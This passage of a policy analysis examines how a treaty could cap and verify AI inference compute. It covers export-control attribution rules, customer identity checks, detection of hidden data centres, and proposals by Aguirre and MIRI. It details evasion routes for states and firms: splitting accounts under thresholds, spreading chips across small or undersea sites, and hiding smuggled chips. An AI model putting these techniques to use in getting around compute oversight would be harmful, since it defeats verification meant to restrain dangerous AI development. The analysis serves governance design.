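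Counting inference compute against the user's state assigns ordinary commercial use to the state that benefits from it. But the evidence of a user's location is the weakest, because a user can disguise a network address in seconds. The rule is also hard to apply to agents that work for weeks on a company's standing instructions, with no particular person at a keyboard.

American export controls use the headquarters rule. Guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they operate. (D:5 is the American list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.) A licensing rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 uses a wider test. Applicants must list remote users located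 in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. This suits export control, where one government only wants to catch every relevant customer, but it doesn't work for national quotas, because inference by an Indonesian company's subsidiary in Shanghai would count against both Indonesia's quota and China's.

There is a good security argument for the headquarters rule. The Chinese company controls the chips it rents, and could stop serving programmers in Jakarta tomorrow and give the capacity to its own research agents. But under this rule, a state whose companies sell successfully abroad would use up its allowance on foreign consumers.

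A workable compromise would be to count use against the host state's allowance by default and let the host transfer it to another state that agrees to accept it. The 1.7 hours would then count against Malaysia's allowance until China or Indonesia accepted them. Because that allowance would be limited, Malaysia would have a strong reason to find out who its customers are and to turn away those whose governments refused the transfer.

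The rule would also settle the case of the state with 20,000 H100s, an allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month and a reseller that won't name its customers. The site performs 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP a month, half of it for the reseller. Unexplained use would count against the host state, so the host would be in breach until other governments had accepted at least 0.54 × 10^25 FLOP, or 70% of the reseller's share.

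States could abuse such transfers. A friendly government with unused allowance might agree to count use that has nothing to do with it against its own cap, in effect giving that allowance away. Total world use would still stay within the sum of the caps, but a treaty meant to restrain one particular rival would probably have to limit how much that rival could transfer.

### Customers behind customers

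Transfers only work if the host can find out whom the inference was for, and many buyers get it through one or two intermediaries. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) distinguishes inference that companies buy through an API, as "seats" for their staff, or as a feature embedded in other software. An accounting program with embedded inference, for example, might send thousands of firms' invoices to a model under a single API key. The provider then has a precise token count for the software company but doesn't know which firms, or which countries, the work was for. The software company knows its customers and could divide the total among them, but it may have no duty to keep usage records for each one.

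A reseller is harder to deal with, because hiding its customers' identities can be part of the service it sells. Its traffic may look just like an ordinary software company's. If several people share an account, the provider may see nothing unusual except logins from distant places at the same hour.

Shell companies can also make it hard to tell who is behind a company that rents out chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, shows that this difficulty remains even when the customer is large and known by name. American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An inspector who looked only at the place of registration would have attributed Megaspeed's use to Singapore. Under the headquarters rule, the answer depends on who ultimately owns or controls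 the company, which corporate investigators would have to establish because it can't be determined from computer logs.

A customer can also split its work to stay below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split bank deposits. If providers must identify anyone who uses more than 10,000 chip-hours a month, a company that wants a million can open 101 accounts and use about 9,900 on each. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring and propose a way to detect it from what cloud providers can realistically observe.

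Their optimism seems reasonable for a large job inside one cloud. A hundred accounts that start in the same week, pay from related bank accounts and run just under the limit would stand out. Inference is a harder case than training because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which links the parts of the job, whereas 101 groups of agents can work on separate problems without any contact. The company could also spread its accounts over ten providers, so that each saw only about ten. The providers, or an auditor with access to all ten, would then have to compare customer lists, and they could not compare prompts under zero-retention contracts.

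### The American rule on remote access

The US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first large-scale test of attribution. The US government decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not subject to export controls and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described the new rule as aligning the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

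Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so if a data centre begins serving such customers years after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers when the Bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

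At their 16-bit peak, the roughly 760 H100s that the threshold allows could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, a fifth of the national allowance in the earlier example. Because the threshold is based on chip capacity, a cloud provider can check it without knowing anything about tokens. This makes the rule much easier to apply than a cap on use, but a customer who leaves 800 rented H100s idle is over the threshold while one who runs 700 day and night is under it.

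The rule seems to cover inference on purpose, although its summary mentions only training. Elsewhere in the document, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to control computing power that companies could use for the "training or running" of advanced models. The type of work matters only for the recommender-system exemption, which could be hard to enforce because a cloud provider that bills by chip-hours can't tell from its invoices whether an online shop is running recommendations or research agents.

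Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning centres networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test probably works better for training, which is easier to run on machines with fast connections between them. If a Chinese company rented 750 H100s from each of 20 independent data centres that had no other Chinese customers, it would have 15,000 H100s and could run inference on them almost as well as in one building, but no single centre would cross the threshold. The Bureau might argue that the centres become linked once the customer spreads its requests over them, but none of the 20 operators would necessarily know that the customer was also renting from the other 19. Closing this gap in a treaty would require adding up each customer's use across all providers.

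It is less clear how the rule treats companies that sell tokens instead of chips. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which could include an API. But a customer who buys tokens isn't assigned particular chips, so someone has to convert its token use into chip capacity. At a million tokens per chip-hour, 760 H100s process about 550 billion tokens a month, so a Chinese customer who bought more than that would in effect exceed the threshold. With a model a tenth of the size, the same chips might process ten times as many tokens.

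The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as requiring the party that exports or transfers the chips to file them. These reports would be a useful source for a registry of chips in the five countries, but they come from companies in the supply chain, which don't measure what the chips do.

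An exporter's "knowledge" is a weak point, because an honest exporter who has been deceived about a customer's ownership may not have it. The rule also puts pressure on host governments by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. A treaty between rivals could hardly rely on one party's power to punish third countries, but it could similarly hold hosts responsible for finding out who their customers are. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggest that companies raise problems with the threshold and the method of adding up linked centres.

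### Identity checks and privacy

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and several proposals would extend this "know your customer" duty to compute providers. Ansari traces the idea to Egan and Heim, who wanted cloud companies to identify customers that use their chips for advanced AI development. Heim and colleagues later proposed that the companies also keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules against them. These proposals were mostly about training, where a provider deals with a few large, identifiable customers who book machines for long periods. API providers instead handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software with no person involved.

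The American rule of January 2026 requires a company that receives chips to screen its remote users, and requires the licence applicant to name those with ties to the listed countries, so the government has a list before the chips leave the United States. The November 2026 rule relies instead on due diligence about ownership, and only use above the threshold leads to a licence application. A list is more useful for attribution, but it goes out of date as customers change. Under a treaty, the provider would probably have to update it every month, along with each customer's total.

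Model providers already do some identity checks. Anthropic, for example, may ask for identity documents or biometric data in certain circumstances. But an account name and a working credit card do not prove who owns a company, and Ansari distinguishes account identity from the full checks that banks perform.

The main objection is privacy. Ansari, drawing on work by Bernabei and colleagues, points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on people far more than monitoring training runs does. Query logs can contain a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's strategy, while training logs show what a company is building. An international agreement might put those query logs within reach of a foreign government.

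Much of this objection goes away if the agreement limits only the quantity of inference. To count inference against a state's limit, an inspector needs to know the customer's identity and country, the site, the model, the chip-hours and the tokens. None of that requires the text of prompts or outputs, so customers could keep their zero-retention contracts. The auditor could also see the customers' names while the other governments saw only a total for each country.

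A threshold would also protect nearly all individuals. At a million tokens per chip-hour, a threshold of 10,000 chip-hours a month is about 10 billion tokens. The programmer in Jakarta could run the 3-million-token job more than 3,000 times a month before having to show a passport. A startup with a popular product might exceed the threshold, but most startups could cope with one ownership check.

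If auditors do not read customers' text, they lose the best evidence for spotting resellers and split accounts, since they can tell more easily from prompts than from token counts whether a hundred customers are really one. They also could not tell what the inference was for. A provider might search its own logs for suspicious patterns and pass on only the customers' names, but that works only if the provider keeps the text and its government wants those customers found. An agreement that limited only certain uses, such as AI research or hacking, would need far more access to content than one that limited total use, which would give customers with confidential work good reason to move it to their own hardware.

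## On-premise inference and undeclared sites

On-premise inference means running a model on your own servers, as a bank or a ministry might do to keep its prompts from a cloud provider. It produces neither a cloud invoice nor a provider's token log. Much of it is done openly, and the owner may be willing to declare the chips and let inspectors see them. But a state that wants to exceed a cap can leave a whole site undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the task of checking that known data centres account for all their use from the task of checking that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

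### Who runs models outside the cloud

A company's own servers leave the most evidence. They came from a supplier, they appear in the accounts as an asset, and the company pays for their electricity and for staff who know what the servers do. A government can demand records of all this. It has less evidence of how much inference the servers ran, because the company keeps the only log and there is no cloud bill to compare it with.

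A military site may contain the same equipment, but its owner can refuse entry. Scher and Thiergart expect political trouble from any rule that makes states declare every medium-sized data centre, because the list would include those running classified networks. Outsiders can still learn from contracts and construction who built a site and roughly how big it is, but not what its chips are running. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), for example, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres, at least 88 of them with documented ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. Strider, which sells this kind of intelligence, projected a total capacity of more than 750 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 760,000 H100s if it means 16-bit operations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states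 could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years, partly by installing special hardware in the data centres, but a state would probably be least willing to accept a rival's devices at a military site.

Consumer machines running open-weight models leave much less evidence. A verifier could count the graphics cards sold and perhaps the downloads of a model, but anyone can copy the weights from disk to disk. Scher and Thiergart point out that a laptop can run a small model, so if small models ever became dangerous enough, governments might have to monitor personal computers. Ansari cites the argument that capable open-weight models make control through cloud providers partly obsolete. Owners can also retrain such a model to remove its refusals.

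Several owners can also share a model that none of them could hold alone. Suppose a model has 60 layers, which each token passes through in order, and ten people each store six of them. The first computer runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the tenth produces a token. If the model represents a token with 10,000 16-bit numbers, each transfer is only 20 kilobytes, which a home connection can handle. Delay is a bigger problem, because ten transfers of 30 milliseconds each take 0.3 seconds. One conversation therefore gets about three tokens a second, although the network can work on many conversations at once.

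The computers in a public network of this kind need a way to find each other, so an investigator can join and record their addresses. An investigator can't do this with a private network, but Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large-scale attempt to pool consumer hardware.

### What one server can do

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in mid-2025, has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for the weights and the intermediate results of many requests. A model with three trillion parameters would need three such servers.

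The server has to read 16 GB of active weights to write each token for a single user. Its chips can together read about 27,000 GB a second, so that user can get at most about 1,700 tokens a second. Real speeds are far lower because the chips also have to wait for each other. If the server handles many requests at once and reaches 10% of its peak speed, it writes about 12,000 tokens a second, enough for about 250 agents at 50 tokens a second each. Suppose the server costs $300,000, lasts four years and draws 8 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its tokens then cost about 21 cents per million if it is always busy, and about $2 per million if it is busy a tenth of the time.

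A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory and 800 GB/s of memory bandwidth could only just hold the same model and would generate at most 50 tokens a second. A gaming card with 32 GB of memory could hold a model of around 50 billion parameters.

How soon a frontier capability reaches one of these machines depends on when someone releases the weights of a comparable model and how quickly its hardware needs shrink. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. If the hardware needed to run a model shrank at the same rate, a capability that now needs eight chips would need only one in just under two years, and one that needs 100 servers would need only one server in a little over four years. The estimate dates from 2024 and is about training, so the real delays may be much shorter.

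*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, about one server's worth, to develop around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

But a single server gives its owner access to a capability without producing much output. The server above would take about four months to generate the 130 billion tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, and it would be running a much weaker model than OpenAI's. Generating them in 88 hours, as the project did, would take 33 servers. Running a million agents on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 100,000 H100s, as before. That many chips wouldn't fit in a spare room, although they could be split across sites.

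### Why inference is harder to find than training

Training moves far more data between chips than inference does. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections to the weights at 16 bits is 2 trillion bytes, and the chips have to combine such sets repeatedly. An inference site with 1,000 H100s running 10,000 agents would produce about 500,000 tokens, or 2 million bytes, per second, which is less traffic than a few households streaming films. At that rate, sending one set of training corrections would take more than eleven days.

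Developers are getting better at training across distant sites, which narrows this difference. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could train on 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000, and think it would accept a 30% higher cost to do so. For inference, the state wouldn't need any new technique, because it could copy the weights to each site on a disk.

Breakdowns also disrupt inference less than training. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. One failure can stop a whole training run, so technicians have to be close by. If an inference server fails, only the agents running on it stop. The operator can leave the broken machine alone for months, so the site needs fewer visits and fewer people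 know about it.

For closed models, governments could guard the weights instead of searching for every place they might be run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that keeping the weights in a few closely watched data centres may be the only chance to monitor inference. They warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. Guarding weights would also not help with models whose weights are already public, or with a state that hides its own copy.

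### What satellites and electricity records can find

An AI data centre's cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations make it recognisable from above, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These features are less distinctive at smaller sites. The table uses estimates from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and adds a column for the number of agents a site could run at 10% of peak speed, again assuming 100 billion active parameters.

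| H100-equivalents | Power | Agents | Visible equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1 million | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 100,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1,000 | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

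Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. Their main evidence is Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and even a classifier that missed only half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time.

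A government would also need to know how often such a classifier raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, searching a million commercial buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Satellite images are therefore most useful alongside other evidence, such as building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the images as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

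Electricity records can also fail to reveal an undeclared site. A data centre's load is high and almost constant day and night, but so is that of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, so a large AI site could be mistaken for one from its electricity bill. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart consider too little to reveal it. The suspected state may also control the utilities that hold the records, and it could avoid the grid altogether by using its own generators or naval reactors.

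More efficient chips make the 10 MW boundary less useful every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site with the same mix of chips would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about 23,000 then.

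All of this assumes that no site is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Teague and colleagues examined hiding the chips on the seabed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 2 to 9 hectares. In most coastal currents, its heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect it, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Even then, its sound could easily be mistaken for that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

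Building the underwater site would be much harder to hide, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps half of those or fewer can lay the power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheating state to prefer mines or disguised industrial buildings. But their biggest objection to the seabed is that training requires constant maintenance, and this matters less for inference. When Microsoft left 864 servers without AI chips on the seabed off Orkney for two years, fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. An underwater inference site would still be expensive, but it is more plausible than an underwater training site.

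### Suppliers, inspectors and informants

Supplier data can often show who bought a chip without showing where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located the sites of only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Many medium-sized sites also escape notice. According to Epoch AI, cited in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

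Random sampling works even for very large numbers of known chips, but a sample drawn from a state's own declaration cannot include chips that the state left out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, in which a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90% chance of catching a violation that uses 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year. For one that uses 100,000, they would have to examine 58,000. These numbers are of the same order of magnitude as the roughly 140,000 items a year that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines in its inventories.

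To find undeclared sites, inspectors need the right to visit places that aren't on the declared list. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has used this right in the decades since the treaty took effect. Someone also has to suspect a particular building before a government can demand an inspection, and a government that is often wrong will find it harder to ask again.

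The suspicion may well come from a whistleblower. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the American securities regulator does, and offering asylum to them and their families. The regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, thinks a large hidden network could not stay secret. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a network with tens of thousands of sites, each of which technicians have to visit for setup and maintenance. This argument is less convincing for inference, because the sites can be fewer and larger and need fewer repairs. The technicians may also have nothing to report, since a rack of servers running secret research agents looks just like one serving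 customers.

Intelligence agencies would also look for undeclared sites, and the history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of their chances of finding them. An analysis by the political science site Good Authority found that British and American estimates of nuclear proliferation were correct well over 90% of the time, while those from continental Europe were wrong half the time. These figures measure the accuracy of judgements about the spread of nuclear technology, so they do not show how much of a hidden stock would escape notice. An agency can correctly judge that a country has a weapons programme and still make a poor estimate of how many weapons it has.

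Estimates of stock sizes have been much less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* reports that American agencies' past projections of China's warheads varied considerably, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's were consistently higher than the others. A CIA article on North Korea quotes a 2005 commission's finding that the United States knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many of its most dangerous adversaries. These sources don't provide an error rate that negotiators could apply to chips, so any figure for the share of chips a state could hide is an assumption.

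### Hiding 5% of 3 million chips

Suppose a state has 3 million H100-equivalents, declares 2.85 million and hides the other 150,000, or 5%. The hidden chips could exceed Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, by half. At 10% of peak speed, they could run 1.5 million agents and perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP a month, nearly four times the national allowance in the earlier examples. To keep the hidden stock below the limit, verifiers would have to account for at least 96.6% of the state's chips.

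At the Omaha site's cost and power per H100-equivalent, the hidden chips would cost about $6.8 billion and draw 180 MW. At a single site, they would be easy to see from space, so the state would split them up. If it builds 15 sites of 10,000 chips each and verifiers have a 10% chance of finding each site, they have a 79% chance of finding at least one. If it builds 150 sites of 1,000 chips each and the chance per site falls to 1%, they still have a 78% chance. Using smaller sites helps the state only if sites a tenth of the size are more than ten times harder to find. Clymer's results suggest that this is true for detection by satellite images at around 10 MW.

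Spreading inference across many small sites probably does not make a leak by an informant less likely. One large site might employ 300 people who know its purpose, while 150 small ones with ten each would employ 1,500. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year rises from 26% to 78%. A state would choose its staff for loyalty and tell most of them as little as possible, so the real chances could be far lower, but with many sites it would still have to trust more people.

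Verifiers would do best with a complete list of the chips that manufacturers had delivered to the state. They could pick 45 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 5% of the chips were at hidden sites, there would be a 90% chance that the state failed to produce at least one. This is far easier than finding 150 anonymous buildings, but it only works for chips on the list, so a state planning to cheat would hide chips that it had smuggled in or made itself.

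The hidden chips could also be more useful when combined with the declared ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses the 95% of its compute that is under verification to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, and the covert 5% for the rest of the work. The declared sites would be running real inference, so inspectors who checked only whether they were doing so would find nothing wrong.

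Koopmanschap and Barten see one advantage for verifiers if a treaty reliably tracks every new chip. Verifiers would then only need to find the hidden stock that existed when the treaty began, because nobody could add to it. The stock would also shrink as chips failed, but slowly. If 5% of the 150,000 chips failed each year, the state would still have 116,000 after five years, and the total would take eight years to fall below the limit.

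## Setting a cap, and what wears it down

The lower a treaty's cap, the less hidden hardware it takes to exceed it. The 150,000 hidden chips in the last example were enough to exceed Aguirre's limit. *A Narrow Path*, another proposal for an international agreement, sets a limit ten times lower, at 10^19 FLOP/s, which 10,000 of those chips would reach. The parties also have to agree on what the cap applies to, because limits on a site, a project and a country restrict different things.

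### What a cap can apply to

| What the treaty caps | What this prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at one site | A large concentration of capacity | Smaller sites that work together |
| Speed of one AI system | Very large teams of agents on one problem | The same work done more slowly, or by separate systems |
| Computation behind one output | Huge training runs and very long projects | Any number of projects below the limit |
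| A country's total use | Large volumes of work, such as mass hacking | One project that takes the whole allowance |
| Share spent on AI research | A shift of compute from customers to research | Research that grows along with the total |
| Budget for one request | A single very long chain of reasoning | Agents that spread a job over many requests |

A speed limit sets a minimum time for a job. A project that needs 10^26 FLOP takes at least 11.6 days under a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, and 116 days under a limit of 10^19. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have been legal under either limit, because on the earlier estimates it averaged between 8 × 10^17 and 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s over its 88 hours.

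A limit on the share of compute used for AI research targets the use that many governments would fear most. The AI Futures Project suggests minimum compute allocations, which the government would adjust as it measured the capabilities of frontier models. A minimum for customers or safety research limits the compute left for everything else. Data on how companies split their compute probably exist already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates tracking the split as moderately to highly feasible, because companies watch their compute closely to control costs, and expects the main difficulty to be sorting uses into categories.

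But capping a share does little to limit the amount when the total is growing fast. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a developer that uses half its compute to make its models more capable, while its total compute doubles every six months. If a treaty cut that share to a quarter, the developer's research compute would return to its old level in six months. Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so even at first the cut would slow progress by only about 29%. The numbers are illustrative, but any share cap has this weakness while companies keep buying chips.

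The AI Futures Project also suggests capping the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research. Enforcing this cap would not require counting FLOP, but outside evaluators would need access to companies' unreleased models. Companies could still run any number of models below the cap.

The budget for one request is the easiest of these to state. Caparelli Piochi proposes checking each provider's declared maximum budget against signed technical specifications and audit-grade logs. The developer of an open-weight model could only state the budget in the model's documentation, because other people run the model.

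A treaty could turn the declaration into a limit of, say, 100,000 tokens per call. An agent with a three-million-token job would then need at least 30 calls, passing notes from each to the next. It would lose some detail in the notes and spend some compute rereading them, but it would probably finish the job.

### Aguirre's two limits

*Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, makes the fullest proposal for capping inference, in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. It sets two hard limits: no output may take more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including the training of every model that contributed, and no system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would have to report models that exceed 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. When Aguirre proposed the 10^27 FLOP limit in 2025, it was above the training compute of any existing model. Aguirre accepts that compute is a very imperfect proxy for capability,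 but values it because inspectors can measure it.

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* set out the stages. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year, companies would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running, and would send the governor data on the cluster's use. The chips' seller would be the governor by default, but the chips could instead require signatures from several parties.

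The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip holders would report their computation to both their home government and the agency, and later the hardware would report to the agency directly. The agency and the member states would agree on limits, which the members would write into law. Members would restrict exports of advanced hardware to non-members.

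The plan's first stage restricts only training. Its speed limit on inference depends on permissions and meters that come later, so the plan offers little protection against existing models in its first year.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give compute thresholds: Aguirre's, *A Narrow Path*, MIRI's draft agreement, and *Building the Pause Button*, a plan for a global system of compute controls. Only the first two limit speed.

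| Proposal | Prohibited total | Prohibited speed | Licensing, reporting or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None | None given |
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s |

The compute totals that the proposals prohibit differ by a factor of a thousand. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and the proposals leave different margins for that uncertainty.

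### Where one system ends

Aguirre's speed limit applies to a "system" of connected neural networks and other software. Ten thousand agents that share notes on a proof could count as one system or ten thousand, and the limit means very little until the treaty specifies which.

Inspectors could count together all the chips that a fast network connects, as Aguirre's rule on permissions does. They can check the cables, but agents hardly need fast connections to work together, because an agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces only about 200 bytes of text a second. Two halls of 60,000 H100s each, connected only by an ordinary internet line, could therefore run agents as one research team at a combined 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s while each hall stayed under the limit.

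Aguirre's causal graph would treat the two halls as one system, because notes from one could change the other's output. This matches the limit's purpose much better, but someone would have to trace the messages, and an employee who rewrote the notes on the way might break the causal chain.

A treaty could also add up all the agents working on one project, using the pointers between jobs in the logs Dean and Larsen propose. But that would give operators a reason to report one project as five.

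The most workable rule is probably to presume that all of a developer's internal inference is one system unless the developer can show that parts of it exchange no information. Requests from unrelated customers would count separately. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research. If the company has a million H100-equivalents and uses half of that research compute for inference, the system would have a peak speed of 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than three times Aguirre's limit. The rule would thus restrict a large automated research staff but not chatbots. A government that controlled several developers could still divide the work among them to stay under the limit.

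### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit training but not how much inference anyone may run. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for smaller training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Existing models could keep running, but any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

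The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, monitored facilities must be able to confirm that their chips are not used for prohibited research. A company could therefore run a million agents on an old model, but could not use them to design a better one. Inspectors would need to know something about what the agents were doing, which a cap on quantity does not require.

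Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. If it is too late for that, and a model could cause a catastrophe just by running or could automate much of AI development, they say governments would have to control inference as well as training, with "more invasive measures". Inspectors would then have to measure ordinary work that may be serving hospitals and banks, and perhaps find out who it is for, whereas a ban on large training runs requires them to recognise one kind of work.

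That point may have arrived. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, a think tank, thinks their letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating that research. If so, a treaty signed now would need to limit inference from the start, because existing models could continue the research if left running.

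### Means of enforcement

Provider rate limits are the only one of these devices in everyday use for inference. In May 2026, according to Ansari, Anthropic's published limits ran from 30,000 input tokens a minute for its lowest tier to 10 million for its highest. A customer constantly using the higher limit would process 432 billion input tokens a month. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, that would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the national allowance of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier examples. A government could tighten such a limit without new equipment, and providers already suspend customers who break their rules.

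Rate limits apply to accounts, so they don't add up to a national cap by themselves. Anthropic's don't distinguish inference that must stay in the United States from inference that can run anywhere, because both draw on the same quota. Rate limits also don't restrict people who run models on their own servers. Ansari considers rate limiting partly effective against a powerful state that operates the service itself, and seventeen of the survey's twenty mechanisms inadequate. But such a state can change its own settings.

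With a metered licence, the chip stores an allowance of computation, subtracts from it as it works, and needs a new signed licence when the allowance runs out. In Petrie's design, as described by Ansari, thousands of small security circuits spread over the chip each check the licence and disable a piece of essential logic if the licence has expired. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. A different design, described by the research institute RAND, would let an unlicensed chip continue at 1% of its performance.

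At the site with 20,000 H100s and an allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month, each chip would receive a licence for 5 × 10^20 FLOP. At 30% of peak speed, the licences would run out after 19.5 days. Under RAND's scheme, the whole site would then have the computing power of 200 H100s until the next month. The meter would count both training and inference, so a separate cap on inference would still need a way to distinguish the two.

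No chip can do this yet in a way that would withstand a determined government. Ansari considers the off-switches no readier than the meters, which still need research. The operation counters already in H100s would be the cheapest starting point, but engineers designed them for debugging and software can access them.

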